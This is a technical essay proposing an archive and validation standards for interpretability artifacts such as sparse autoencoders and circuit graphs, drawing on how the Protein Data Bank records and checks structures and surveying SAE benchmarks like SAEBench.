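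Other software uses different labels. The configuration of a small test SAE on Hugging Face has `parent_model_name` and `dict_size` where SAELens has `model_name` and `d_sae`, and it splits the hook point into two fields. A person can match the labels in a minute, but a program that reads thousands of dictionaries needs a translation for every library. Hugging Face also gives each repository a model card, where uploaders describe their work. Much of the card is free text, so it is useful to readers but unreliable as input to an automated check.

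Neuronpedia asks for very little when someone offers it an SAE. Contributors fill in a form that takes less than five minutes and get a reply within 72 hours, a process that Neuronpedia's *Upload Your SAEs* calls "somewhat manual". A copy of Neuronpedia's instructions on ecosyste.ms describes how contributors can also prepare the files themselves. They upload the SAE to Hugging Face and add an entry for it to a list in SAELens. They then choose a text, run a program that collects the passages on which each feature is most active, and email Neuronpedia to get the results uploaded. The template for the SAELens entry includes the language model's name, the location of the files, the average number of active features and the SAE's expected address on Neuronpedia, but has no place for the training text, the seed or the code version. Those may be in the configuration file, but no step in the instructions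 checks that they are.

These gaps are visible on Neuronpedia. Its page for feature 5,522 of a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary, for layer 22 of the 4-billion-parameter chat model, gives the explanation "JSON schema format". The page also names the text used to compute the feature's statistics and gives its size as 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens each. Below that is the message "No Configuration Found".

### A minimum record for an SAE

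An archive could require the seven items below in addition to the SAE's weights. For each item, the table shows what SAELens already saves and what would fail without it.

| Item | In SAELens settings | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the language model | Name only | Every check that uses activations, since they may come from a different model |
| Layer, hook point and any scaling of the activations | Yes | Measuring reconstruction error, since the SAE receives the wrong numbers |
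| Training text, with its version and order | Location of the dataset | Confirming that the test text was not used in training |
| Number of training tokens | Yes | Comparing training methods fairly |
| Random seed | Yes | Repeating the training run, or confirming that two SAEs come from separate runs |
| Code version | Yes | Tracing a strange result to a software bug |
| Held-out text | Not among the main settings | Reproducing the reported reconstruction error |

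A hash, a short string that a program computes from a file, is more dependable than a name because in practice any change to the file changes the hash. Neuronpedia's settings for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a modified version of Llama-3.1-8B, list the language model as "meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B" because the underlying software supports the original and Neuronpedia swaps in the modified weights. Someone who relied on that name could test a dictionary on the wrong language model and conclude that the dictionary was bad.

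Hook point names also vary between libraries. One position in GPT-2 is called `blocks.1.hook_resid_post` in one library and `transformer.h.1` in another. Neuronpedia's interp-engine, a program for reading and changing activations, now has 34 standard hook points that apply across different families of language models. An archive could adopt them as its permitted terms. Tests of interp-engine also give a good reason to record the code version. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) reports that interp-engine's developers compared it with other software on more than fifty language models and found several incorrect outputs in the other programs. A dictionary trained on faulty activations could reconstruct those activations well but reconstruct the correct ones badly.

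A deposit should give more than the name of its training text. Hugging Face's *openwebtext-llama3 / sae_lens.json* describes a tokenized dataset whose maker shuffled it without recording a seed. Anyone can download that copy, but if it disappeared, nobody could rebuild the same order from the original text. Google hasn't published the text used to train the base-model dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2, so their entries would have to leave this item blank. The archive should still accept them, and could test them on text written after their release, which can't have been in the training data.

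The seed is the least important item because most checks can run on the finished weights, which the archive holds. But SAELens already records the seed, so requiring it would add no work for depositors who use SAELens.

Explanations need their own short record because their wording depends on the language model that wrote them, its prompt, its settings, and the passages or other data it received. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, call these choices "vibes-based". Without a record, a reader who finds two different explanations for one feature can't tell whether the authors disagreed or used different prompts.

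An informative identifier can't replace these fields. According to Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder*, Neuronpedia builds its SAE identifiers from the language model, the layer, a description and the author. GPT2-SMALL@9-RES-JB, for example, is Joseph Bloom's SAE for the residual stream at layer 9 of GPT-2 Small. This is convenient, but if the layer turns out to be wrong, the identifier is wrong too. The wwPDB assigns its codes automatically and puts no information in them, so it can correct any field without changing the code.

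### A minimum record for a circuit graph

A graph's record has to identify the language model, the set of transcoders and the software that traced the connections, because the graph depends on all three.

| Item | Neuronpedia's current rule | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, as exact tokens | Required | Any attempt to repeat the analysis |
| Hash of the language model | Name required | Recomputing the edges, or repeating an intervention |
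| Identifier and hash of each transcoder | Link optional | Recomputing the graph, or finding every graph that a faulty transcoder affects |
| Generator, with its version and settings | Optional | Telling a change of software from a change in the result |
| Pruning thresholds | Optional | Comparing two graphs for completeness |
| Error nodes | No rule | Estimating how much of the computation the features miss |
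| Interventions | No field | Testing whether the graph is faithful |

Pruning removes the nodes and edges that influence the output least. With a node threshold of 0.8, the value in Neuronpedia's example, the software keeps the smallest set of nodes that together account for at least 80% of the influence. Lowering the threshold produces a smaller graph of the same computation. A reader who doesn't know the thresholds could mistake a heavily pruned graph for evidence of a simple mechanism. The safest course is to deposit the unpruned graph and store the thresholds as display settings.

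The record of an intervention should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat it. For the Dallas graph, that means a list of the Texas and California features, the factors of −4 and 10, and the probabilities of "Austin" and "Sacramento" before and after. The archive could then rerun the intervention and calculate a score itself. That would be better than asking depositors for their own score, since they could choose whichever method gave their graph the best result.

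Depositors will often use transcoders that someone else made. In a similar situation, the PDB requires researchers who refine a new atomic model against another group's data to cite the original entry, and the wwPDB won't release the new model until a peer-reviewed paper describes it. An interpretability archive should copy the citation rule but not the requirement for a paper, which would exclude most of the graphs that people make on Neuronpedia. The archive can rerun a graph more easily than a journal can review it.

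Filling in all of this by hand could be a heavy burden for a graph that takes a few seconds to generate. Neuronpedia could fill in most of the record automatically for graphs made on its own site, because its servers generate them, and the user would have to supply only the interventions. Graphs from other software would take more effort to deposit, at least until that software could write the same fields.

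### Artifacts from closed models

Outsiders can't repeat an analysis of a closed model, even with a complete record of it. Neuronpedia's public menus already include an Anthropic paper's graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, as well as graphs of Gemma-2-2B. Readers can rebuild the Gemma graphs with the tracing library that Anthropic released, but not the Haiku ones.

One solution is to deposit the activations themselves. All the activations used in training would take up too much space. According to the guide to saev, a library for training SAEs on image models, a single layer's activations for 1.2 million images take up 723 gigabytes. A held-out sample is more manageable. If a language model has 10,000 activations per token at the relevant layer, a million tokens need about 40 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Anyone could then measure how well the dictionary reconstructs the sample.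 But stored activations can't show what the language model would have done after an intervention, so they are little help in checking whether a graph is faithful. The archive would also have to trust that the company had supplied genuine activations.

A trusted outside group with access to the weights could recompute a graph, repeat the interventions, and publish the results without revealing the weights. If the company deposited a hash of the weights beforehand, the group could confirm that it had received the right model. But the company would have to agree to this arrangement and keep the old model available, and it would be hard to do this for every graph that a company publishes.

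The archive could also put these artifacts in a separate category, as the PDB did with structures predicted purely by computation. The wwPDB stopped accepting them on 15 October 2006, after an expert workshop, and moved the existing ones to a separate archive, where anyone can still download them. In 2018 developers extended the PDB's dictionary to cover predicted structures, reusing its terms where possible and adding new ones for details such as a prediction's expected quality, according to *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)*. The US centre's website now displays about a million predicted structures alongside the experimental ones, so separation didn't make the predictions hard to find or use. The wwPDB also has a separate route for structures that combine computation with experimental data. Depositors using it must supply the starting models and the modelling protocol.

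The precedent is imperfect because a graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku, unlike a predicted structure, has measurements of its own behind it, although outsiders can't see them. The graph is more like the X-ray structures that researchers used to deposit without structure factors, and the PDB kept those structures in its main archive.

A separate class for artifacts from closed models seems the best default. Refusing them would exclude some of the field's most important work, and mixing them with artifacts from open models would suggest that outsiders could check both equally well. For each entry, the archive could require a hash of the model's weights and a sample of its activations. It could choose the text for the sample after receiving the dictionary, so that the company that owns the model couldn't train the dictionary on that text. The results of interventions would remain unchecked until the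 company let an outside group repeat them, and the entry should state whether any group had done so.

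## How the Protein Data Bank checks a structure

Once a deposit is complete, the PDB checks whether its atomic model is believable. Software compares the model with known chemistry, looks for problems in the measurements, and calculates how well the model fits the measurements. Staff then review the results and ask the depositor about anything that looks wrong.

### From upload to release

A researcher who has solved a protein structure by X-ray crystallography can run it through the wwPDB's stand-alone validation server before depositing it. The server is anonymous and produces a preliminary report. In 2017 the server and its programming interface handled about 600 runs a week, according to Gore and colleagues, or nearly three for every structure deposited.

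Researchers deposit structures through OneDep, the wwPDB's common system for deposition, checking and curation. They upload the atomic model and the structure factors and fill in the rest of the record. OneDep compares the values with limits in the PDB's dictionary. For example, Rmerge, which shows how well repeated measurements of the same spot agree, normally lies between 0.01 and 0.2, so a researcher who types 13 instead of 0.13 gets a warning.

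OneDep then generates a preliminary validation report. The researcher has to download it and either accept it or upload corrected files. They can submit the deposit and receive an identifier only after accepting the report.

The deposit goes next to a biocurator, a staff member with a background in structural biology or chemistry. As Young, Westbrook and colleagues (2018), in *Worldwide Protein Data Bank biocuration supporting open access*, describe the job, the biocurator:

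1. decides how to represent each molecule, for example as a chain of amino acids or as a ligand, a small molecule bound to the protein
2. matches each ligand to the archive's dictionary of chemical components, or writes a new definition
3. compares the protein's stated sequence with the atomic model and with outside sequence databases
4. works out how many chains the working protein has, since the repeating unit of the crystal may contain only part of it
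5. runs the validation software again and writes to the depositor about any remaining problems.

Some of these steps are hard to automate. If the deposited sequence differs from the database at one position, the researcher may have mutated the protein on purpose or built the wrong amino acid into the atomic model, and the biocurator may have to ask which. The wwPDB had 17 biocurators at the time and received 11,641 deposits in 2016, or nearly 700 each.

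At first, the final report goes only to the depositor, who can pass it on to a journal's referees. The wwPDB publishes the report when it releases the entry.

Depositors replaced the atomic model or the data during the process in 29% of deposits in 2015 and 25% in 2016. Some replacements followed comments from a journal's referees, so not all of them resulted from the archive's own checks. In one six-month period, biocurators raised at least one of their common concerns about roughly 13% of deposits. About a quarter of those concerns involved chirality errors, where the researcher had built part of a molecule as its mirror image, and another quarter involved faulty links between neighbouring units of a chain.

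### Comparing the atomic model with known chemistry

Some checks need only the atomic model. A protein's backbone can twist around two bonds in each amino acid, and most combinations of the two angles would push atoms into one another. A Ramachandran plot shows the combination for every amino acid in a structure. The software compares the plot with a reference set of high-quality structures and counts the Ramachandran outliers, which are amino acids in regions that are almost empty in the reference set. wwPDB's guide to its X-ray reports draws the boundary around 99.95% of the reference set, which leaves out about one amino acid in 2,000. Gore and colleagues give a cut-off of 0.5%, or one in 200.

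The software also checks side chains, the parts that differ from one amino acid to another. Each side chain has a few preferred shapes, and one that resembles none of them counts as a side-chain outlier.

The clashscore measures how often atoms are too close together. The software removes any hydrogen atoms from the atomic model, adds its own in standard positions, and counts the pairs of unbonded atoms that overlap by at least 0.4 Å. The clashscore is the number of these pairs per 1,000 atoms.

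Each bond length and angle gets a Z-score, which is its difference from the expected value divided by the standard deviation. If the expected length of a bond is 1.53 Å and the standard deviation is 0.02 Å, a bond of 1.65 Å has a Z-score of 6. The guide recommends inspecting anything above 5 or below −5. For ligands, the software looks up similar fragments in a database of small-molecule crystal structures and uses a stricter limit of 2.

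Some of these measures are more informative than others. Refinement software pulls bond lengths towards their expected values, so good bond lengths mostly show that the software worked. *On vital aid* (Kleywegt, 2009) calls a check "strong" if it uses information that did not go into building the atomic model, and "weak" otherwise. The Ramachandran plot has traditionally been a strong check because refinement did not aim for good backbone angles. According to Gore and colleagues, the wwPDB chose the headline measures in its reports partly because refinement does not usually optimise them directly. A measure can lose this advantage if software developers start to optimise it.

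### Looking for problems in the measurements

The software also examines the structure factors without the atomic model. It calculates the percentage of expected spots that the researchers recorded and the signal-to-noise ratio, and it looks for spots with implausible intensities. According to the guide, if more than 0.1% of the spots are such outliers, there is generally a fundamental problem with the data, unless the crystal has a particular kind of internal repetition.

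Twinning is a less obvious problem. A twinned crystal consists of two or more regions in different orientations, and their diffraction patterns can overlap so that each measured spot mixes two true intensities. One test takes pairs of spots with intensities I₁ and I₂ and calculates

L = (I₁ − I₂) / (I₁ + I₂)

In an untwinned crystal, L is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so its average absolute value is 0.5. Mixing evens out the intensities, which makes extreme values of L rarer. In a perfect twin, the average falls to 0.375. The guide gives this number for the wrong case. Researchers can still solve a twinned structure, but they have to allow for the twinning when they refine it.

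The Wilson B value estimates how blurred the atoms are on average. Diffraction spots that carry finer detail are weaker, and their intensity falls faster with increasing detail if the atoms vibrate a lot or the crystal is disordered. The software estimates the blur from this decline and reports it alongside the average B factor in the atomic model. The two values are usually similar, so a large gap suggests a problem with one of them.

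### How well the atomic model fits the measurements

The R value compares each measured amplitude, F_obs, with the amplitude that the atomic model predicts, F_calc. Kleywegt (2006), in *Model versus experimental data*, gives the formula, which without its optional weights is

R = Σ | |F_obs| − k|F_calc| | / Σ |F_obs|

The sums run over all the spots, and k puts the two sets of amplitudes on the same scale. An R of 0 means perfect agreement. Statistical theory gives an R of about 0.59 for atoms placed at random.

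R is an unreliable check because refinement works by reducing almost the same quantity. A protein with 1,000 atoms has about 4,000 adjustable numbers, three coordinates and a B factor for each atom. A crystal that diffracts poorly may not yield many more spots than that, so refinement can fit the noise. Brünger proposed Rfree as a remedy in *Free R value* (1992). Rfree uses the same formula as R, but only on the held-out spots, usually 5% to 10% of the total.

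The following made-up example has six spots, and k is 1. The researcher refines against four spots and holds out the other two.

| Spot | Use | Measured | Predicted by a sound atomic model | Predicted by an overfitted one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refinement | 100 | 80 | 90 |
| 2 | Refinement | 80 | 96 | 88 |
| 3 | Refinement | 60 | 48 | 54 |
| 4 | Refinement | 40 | 48 | 44 |
| 5 | Held out | 90 | 70 | 54 |
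| 6 | Held out | 50 | 65 | 77 |

For the sound atomic model, the differences on the first four spots add up to 56 and the measured amplitudes to 280, so R is 0.20. On the held-out spots, the differences add up to 35 and the amplitudes to 140, so Rfree is 0.25. The overfitted atomic model has a better R, 0.10, but its Rfree is 0.45. Kleywegt reports Brünger's advice to treat any structure with an Rfree above 0.40 with caution. A wide gap between R and Rfree is also a warning sign.

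A bad fit can expose mistakes that the chemistry checks miss. Kleywegt describes two structures from 2004 that were determined using the wrong X-ray wavelength, which made the dimensions of the crystal's repeating unit wrong. The geometry looked reasonable, probably because refinement had forced it to, but one structure had an R above 0.3 at 1.6 Å resolution, where it should have been much lower. After refinement with the correct dimensions, R dropped by about 0.1.

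### A protein traced backwards

Before Rfree, crystallographers generally took an R below 0.25 as a sign that a structure was essentially correct. In 1995 Gerard Kleywegt and Alwyn Jones showed how badly this test could fail. They used cellular retinoic-acid-binding protein, whose structure they had already solved (Kleywegt, 2001, *Model Validation*). They deliberately threaded the chain through the electron density in the wrong direction, so that the first amino acid sat roughly where the last one belonged, and then refined the resulting model.

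The refined structure was nonsense, but it had a respectable R and good bond lengths. Its Rfree, however, stayed close to the value expected from randomly placed atoms. Refinement had improved the model's fit to the spots it used, but not its predictions of the spots that were held out.

Crystallographers had already made this mistake by accident. RuBisCO, the enzyme plants use to capture carbon dioxide, has two kinds of chain, and a group in Los Angeles had traced one of them essentially backwards. A group in Uppsala built the same chain correctly and in 1990 defended its version with evidence that didn't depend on refinement. In the Uppsala structure, the amino acids that avoid water formed a well-defined core, and those that had changed little during evolution lay where the chains touched. The piece missing from the shorter bacterial version of the chain was in a loop, where a protein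 can most easily lose a few amino acids. These are all strong checks in Kleywegt's sense, but they required expert knowledge of this particular protein.

Rfree can also fail to expose a wrong structure. *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* examines incorrect structures of a bacterial transport protein. The researchers had refined several copies of the atomic model at once, which gave the software more freedom, and had picked the held-out spots at random. The crystal contained several copies of the protein in related positions, so some held-out spots were closely related to spots used in refinement and were not a fair test. Rfree fell to a value that was not unreasonable for such blurry data. At the time, structures at resolutions of 4.0 to 4.5 Å had an average Rfree of 0.33, with a range from 0.22 to 0.45. An SAE's score on held-out text could be inflated in the same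 way if the training text contained near-copies of that text.

### Why the archive recomputes R

Depositors state their own R and Rfree, but the wwPDB also calculates both from the deposited files, using the depositor's refinement program where it can, and prints the two sets of values side by side. If the values agree, the depositor has probably uploaded the right files and OneDep has read them correctly. If the depositor attached structure factors from a different crystal, the mismatch would show up immediately.

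Small disagreements are normal. According to *PDB_REDO*, a project that re-refines the archive's structures automatically, the recalculated values are usually slightly higher than the reported ones. Depositors may have left out some of the weakest or most extreme spots, or used a different description of the water that fills the gaps in the crystal. In 2019 wwPDB also warned in its FAQ that its software could not run BUSTER, a widely used refinement program, so depositors who used it should expect a difference.

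The check also reveals when a depositor has uploaded a file that marks the wrong spots as held out. Refinement has already used those spots, so the recalculated Rfree comes out too low and is useless as a test. The clearest sign is a recalculated Rfree lower than R, which would hardly ever happen if the spots had really been held out. *Significant reduction in errors associated with nonbonded contacts in protein crystal structures* reports several such entries. This is another reason for an interpretability archive to choose its own test text.

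### Checking one amino acid at a time

R and Rfree describe the whole structure, so one badly placed loop barely changes them. To find it, the software calculates a real-space R value (RSR) for each amino acid. It takes two electron density maps, one calculated from the atomic model alone (ρ_c) and one that also uses the measurements (ρ_o), and compares them at the points around that amino acid:

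RSR = Σ |ρ_o − ρ_c| / Σ |ρ_o + ρ_c|

Some amino acids fit worse than others, and all of them fit worse at poor resolution. The software therefore converts RSR into a Z-score, called RSRZ, by comparing the amino acid with others of the same type in structures of similar resolution. If a leucine has an RSR of 0.20, and comparable leucines average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.04, its RSRZ is 2.5, which is above the outlier cutoff of 2.

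RSRZ isn't independent of the atomic model, because the software takes the phases from the model even for the map that uses the measurements. This tends to make the two maps look more alike than they should. According to the wwPDB's questions page, the software also sometimes draws the map incorrectly, for example for certain twinned crystals, and then reports outliers where the fit is good.

Most ligands appear in too few entries for a reliable Z-score, so for these the validation report gives RSR itself and a correlation between the two maps. A correlation above 0.95 normally means a very good fit, while one around 0.80 or below may mean the measurements don't support the ligand's position.

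### Einstein from noise

Cryo-EM needs different checks because researchers average images that are mostly noise. Software first lines the images up, often by comparing each one with a reference picture of what the molecule might look like. The reference can then appear in the result even if it was never in the images.

In a demonstration known as "Einstein from noise", researchers generated images of pure random noise, shifted each one to the position where it best matched a photograph of Albert Einstein, and averaged them. The average was a recognisable portrait of Einstein. Any noise image happens to match the photograph slightly better in some positions than in others, and the software always picks the best. Averaging preserves the slight resemblance that all the shifted images share, but shrinks the unrelated noise. With 1,000 images, that noise shrinks by a factor of about 32, the square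 root of 1,000.

Cryo-EM researchers guard against this with half-maps. They divide the images at random into two sets, build a separate three-dimensional map from each, and measure how well the two maps correlate at finer and finer levels of detail. The two sets contain different noise, so a detail that appears in both maps probably comes from the molecule. By convention, the resolution of the full map is the level of detail at which the correlation falls to 0.143.

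Half-maps work only if researchers keep the two sets apart during alignment. If they aligned two sets of pure noise to the same photograph of Einstein, both half-maps would show him, and their agreement would look like strong evidence. Researchers therefore start from a very blurred reference, which can't supply fine detail, and then refine each half separately.

Half-maps test the map, and the Q-score tests how well the atomic model fits it. A well-resolved atom should appear in the map as a small peak that fades smoothly with distance. The software samples the map at points up to 2 Å from the atom, leaving out points that are closer to a different atom, and calculates how well those values correlate with an ideal bell-shaped peak:

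Q = Σ(u − ū)(v − v̄) / √[Σ(u − ū)² Σ(v − v̄)²]

Here u stands for the values in the map, v for the values of the ideal peak, and ū and v̄ for their averages. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a score near 0 means the map shows no peak where the researcher placed the atom.

On 1 October 2025 the wwPDB began showing the average Q-score, as a percentile rank among other entries, at the front of the reports for newly released cryo-EM entries. wwPDB (2025) explained that Q-scores closely follow resolution between 1 and 10 Å. An unusually low score for the stated resolution can mean that the map is poor, the atomic model doesn't fit it, or the stated resolution is too optimistic. The Q-score is a weaker check than Rfree because it normally uses the same map that the researchers fitted the model to.

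### Outliers that are real and faults that don't show

An outlier can be a real feature of the protein. Annexin binds calcium, and in PDB entry 2HYV its fiftieth amino acid, a valine, is always a Ramachandran outlier. Gore and colleagues point out that this valine helps hold a calcium ion, so its odd shape is part of how the protein works. A researcher who changed it to improve the score would make the structure less accurate. Gore and colleagues want convincing experimental evidence for unusual features like this one, which is a better standard than demanding a report with no outliers.

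A structure with good overall scores can also have a serious local fault. Entry 1ZK4, an alcohol dehydrogenase, comes from a paper on structures at atomic resolution, the best category of X-ray data. But its NADP, a small molecule the enzyme needs to work, fits the electron density very poorly. Young and colleagues give its RSR as 0.67, and wwPDB's guide marks any ligand above 0.5 as a problem. Someone studying how the enzyme binds NADP would be misled by the part of the structure they cared about most.

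A poor report doesn't keep a structure out of the archive. A depositor can accept a preliminary report full of outliers and submit anyway. Kleywegt wrote in 2009 that there was no way to keep even highly suspicious structures out. The PDB still relies mainly on persuasion, though it can attach a caveat to an entry with a serious unresolved problem. Users therefore have to read the reports, but a fixed threshold would reject some correct structures of difficult proteins and encourage depositors to adjust their atomic models until they just passed.

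### Whether structures improved

X-ray structures have improved by these measures. The spread of Ramachandran scores stayed roughly constant until about 2005 and then began to narrow. Gore and colleagues found that only 25 of the released X-ray structures deposited in 2016 had outliers at more than 5% of their amino acids. The wwPDB deserves only part of the credit, because the improvement began about eight years before depositors started to receive the current reports in August 2013, and refinement software was getting better throughout.

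Requiring crystallographers to deposit their measurements probably helped as well. Gore and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, when depositing them was less common, crystallographers whose structures had a high Rfree were much less likely to do so. The weakest structures were therefore the hardest for others to check.

NMR structures, however, showed no visible improvement in backbone angles, side chains or clashes between 2006 and 2016, and the geometry of ligands in X-ray structures hadn't improved in a decade. Ligand geometry may have stayed the same partly because the feedback came late. The preliminary report contained much less about ligands than the final one, and biocurators found that poor ligand scores were a major reason for depositors to refine their structures again. By then the depositor had finished the structure and often written the paper. A check that researchers can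 run on their own computers while they are still working is likely to change more structures than the same check at the archive.

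## Checking a feature dictionary

Interpretability researchers already have software they can run on a dictionary before they share it. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes eight tests that together take about two hours per sparse autoencoder on one consumer graphics card. The tests cover how well the features reproduce the activations, how well the explanations predict when features are active, and how much the features help with practical tasks. An archive could run similar tests on every deposit. The main difficulty is that a dictionary can score well on all of them and still reveal little about the language model.

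### Measuring the fit

Variance explained compares the SAE's errors with those of a crude guess, which is to predict the average activation x̄ for every token:

variance explained = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and an SAE that does no better than the crude guess scores 0. In a finished dictionary, a score below 0 would usually mean a mistake in the deposit, such as the wrong hook point.

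The score means little without L0, the average number of features active on a token, because a reconstruction gets easier as more features contribute to it. Karvonen and colleagues include principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, as an extreme case. It reconstructs the activations perfectly, but its L0 is about as large as the number of activations, so it simplifies nothing. They also note that an infinitely large dictionary could in theory reconstruct everything with an L0 of 1 and offer no insight. An archive should therefore show variance explained with both L0 and dictionary size.

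Loss recovered measures how much the SAE's errors matter to the language model. The loss is a measure of how badly the language model predicts the next token. The software records it three times: with the original activations, with the SAE's reconstruction in their place, and with zeros in their place. Then

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

Suppose the original loss is 2.5, using the reconstruction raises it to 2.7, and replacing the activations with zeros raises it to 12.5. The loss recovered is (12.5 − 2.7) / (12.5 − 2.5), or 0.98. This score is nearly perfect even though the 0.2 increase in loss means that the language model typically gives the correct token about 18% less probability. The score is high mostly because zeroing the activations raises the loss so much.

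For a transcoder, the software compares the predicted output of the feed-forward block with the real output, and zeroes only that output. Zeroing it usually raises the loss less, because the rest of the language model's working state passes the block unchanged. If zeroing raised the loss only to 3.0, the same increase of 0.2 would give a score of 0.6. An archive should therefore publish all three losses and keep SAEs and transcoders on separate scales. It should also publish its formula, because definitions differ. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes the score as the increase in loss from the reconstruction divided by the increase from zeros. By that definition, the SAE in the first example scores 0.02.

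### Choosing the test text

The archive has to compute these numbers itself, on text the depositor didn't choose, for much the same reason that crystallographers hold out spots to calculate Rfree. SAEBench measures fit on OpenWebText by default, but some researchers train SAEs on OpenWebText, so the default could test those SAEs on their own training data.

Memorisation is probably a minor problem, since SAE training often uses each token only once. A bigger risk is that depositors report results on the kind of text their dictionary handles best. A dictionary trained on English web pages may reconstruct code or conversations much less accurately, and a single score on web pages would not show that. The archive could test every dictionary on several kinds of text and report each result separately.

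It would also need fixed rules for details that depositors might otherwise settle in their own favour. For example, SAEBench ignores the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text, because some SAEs were not trained on them. It measures loss on about 410,000 tokens and sparsity on about 4.1 million. The larger sample can also be used to count dead features, meaning those that never activate, although a feature that responds to one token in ten million could look dead by chance. All of SAEBench's fit measures take nine minutes in total.

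Variance explained is a weak check in Kleywegt's sense, even on new text, because training directly minimizes reconstruction error. It is good for catching broken files and failed training runs, but a high score doesn't show that the features mean anything.

### Testing the explanations

In the standard tests of an explanation, a language model acts as the judge and uses the explanation to predict when the feature is active. For the Texas feature in layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B, the judge in a detection test reads the explanation and a set of passages, and picks out the passages it predicts will activate the feature. In a fuzzing test, the judge reads the explanation and passages with some words highlighted, and decides whether those are the words that activate the feature.

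The same score can mean different things in different set-ups. For each feature, SAEBench gives the judge ten random passages and four that activate the feature. A judge that always answered "no" would be right about 71% of the time, so a score of 0.84 is less impressive than it looks. If half the passages activated the feature, the same strategy would score only 50%. The archive would need to standardize both the mix of passages and the judge. SAEBench uses GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI could change or withdraw. Heap and colleagues used a version of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model that an archive can keep a copy of.

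The choice of activating passages can also make an explanation seem more accurate than it is. SAEBench uses four, two of which are the passages where the feature is most active. The other two are sampled in a way that favours strong activations. An explanation could describe these passages well but be wrong about the feature's weaker activations, which may be far more common.

### Features of a language model that has learned nothing

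Heap and colleagues tested whether good explanation scores require a language model that has learned anything. They took Pythia models, a family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They trained SAEs on the trained and random versions and scored explanations for 100 features from each SAE. The fuzzing scores for the two versions overlapped in the largest model and differed more clearly in the smaller ones.

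In another control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random starting vector every time it appeared. Scores fell almost to chance, so the scoring method doesn't give everything a high score. Without this change, a randomly weighted language model turns the same word into similar activations each time, and an SAE can learn a feature for that word. "The word *lion*" is then an accurate explanation, but it describes the input rather than anything the language model learned.

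One cheap measurement did separate the two cases. For each feature, let pᵢ be the share of its total activation that falls on token i. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, where researchers expect more abstract features, but stayed low in the random models. High entropy alone doesn't show that a feature is abstract, since the control with ever-changing vectors had high entropy and meaningless features. But a feature with high entropy and an accurate explanation probably responds to something more general than a word. An archive could report each feature's entropy and explanation accuracy with almost no extra work.

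The results from Heap and colleagues show that the average explanation score can't establish that SAEs find anything in trained models, though the researchers don't conclude that SAEs find nothing in them.

### Testing whether the features are useful

SAEBench also includes task-based tests. Karvonen and colleagues ran the suite on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, trained on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) later audited the tests. Chanin, who had helped build SAEBench, ran most of them five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so any variation was noise. The table gives the average score and the smallest difference between two single runs that is unlikely to be noise.

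| Test | Task | Minutes per SAE | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Recognise a property of a text, such as its language, from one feature | 3 | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| sae-probes | The same, with 113 datasets in place of 5 | Not reported | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | Make the language model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French | 45 | 0.706 | 0.004 |
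| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Stop a classifier of professions from relying on gender | 6 | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Disable a classifier for one profession without affecting the others | 2 | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| Unlearning | Remove knowledge of dangerous biology and keep other knowledge | 10 | Not tested | Not tested |

Karvonen and colleagues found that fit was a poor guide to the other results. Their best evidence comes from Matryoshka SAEs, in which the first part of the dictionary has to reconstruct the activations on its own during training, then a larger part has to, and so on. This encourages general concepts to keep their own features. These SAEs had a slightly worse fit than the leading designs but the best results on five of the eight measures. Similarly, larger dictionaries generally had better fit and explanation scores, but in most designs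 they were worse at keeping concepts separate.

However, two of those five measures, SCR and TPP, failed Chanin's audit. When the tests changed 500 features at a time, scores on both fell as SAEs trained for longer, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. On artificial data, SCR at its usual setting ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. RAVEL, sparse probing and other artificial data still support the conclusion that fit doesn't predict usefulness, but the evidence is weaker than it first appeared.

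The more reliable tests also have limits. Chanin trained four similar SAEs from three random seeds each and compared their scores on 34 measures. Only seven measures could distinguish the SAEs with confidence, and four of those seven measured fit. The other three were RAVEL's main score and two versions of sae-probes. Chanin used a single language model, so the details may differ for other models. An archive could use sae-probes to spot a poor dictionary, but small differences in score between good ones would mean little.

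All these tasks also rely on concepts that people have already labelled. A dictionary with 65,000 features might have only a few hundred related to those concepts, and the tasks would leave the rest almost entirely untested.

### Absorption

A feature can have a sensible explanation and still miss some of the cases it should cover. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that start with S and another for "snake". "Snake" starts with S, so activating both features on it is redundant. Training rewards sparsity, which encourages the SAE to leave the general feature off and let the "snake" feature carry the first-letter information too. Researchers call this feature absorption. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a "starts with S" feature might respond to 95% of the right tokens and miss an arbitrary 5%.

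Someone who used this feature to monitor a language model would get false reassurance on those 5%. Explanation scores are unlikely to reveal the problem, because the feature responded to all the activating passages, and few of the random passages will contain an exception.

SAEBench looks for absorption by training a simple classifier to recognise each first letter directly from the activations. The classifier gives a direction in activation space that represents the letter. The software then measures how much the expected features contribute along that direction (M) and how much other features contribute in their place (A):

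absorption = A / (A + M)

If the "starts with S" feature contributes 1 on the word "snake" and the "snake" feature contributes 4, the absorption on that word is 0.8. The software averages this over all the words the classifier gets right, counting words without absorption as 0.

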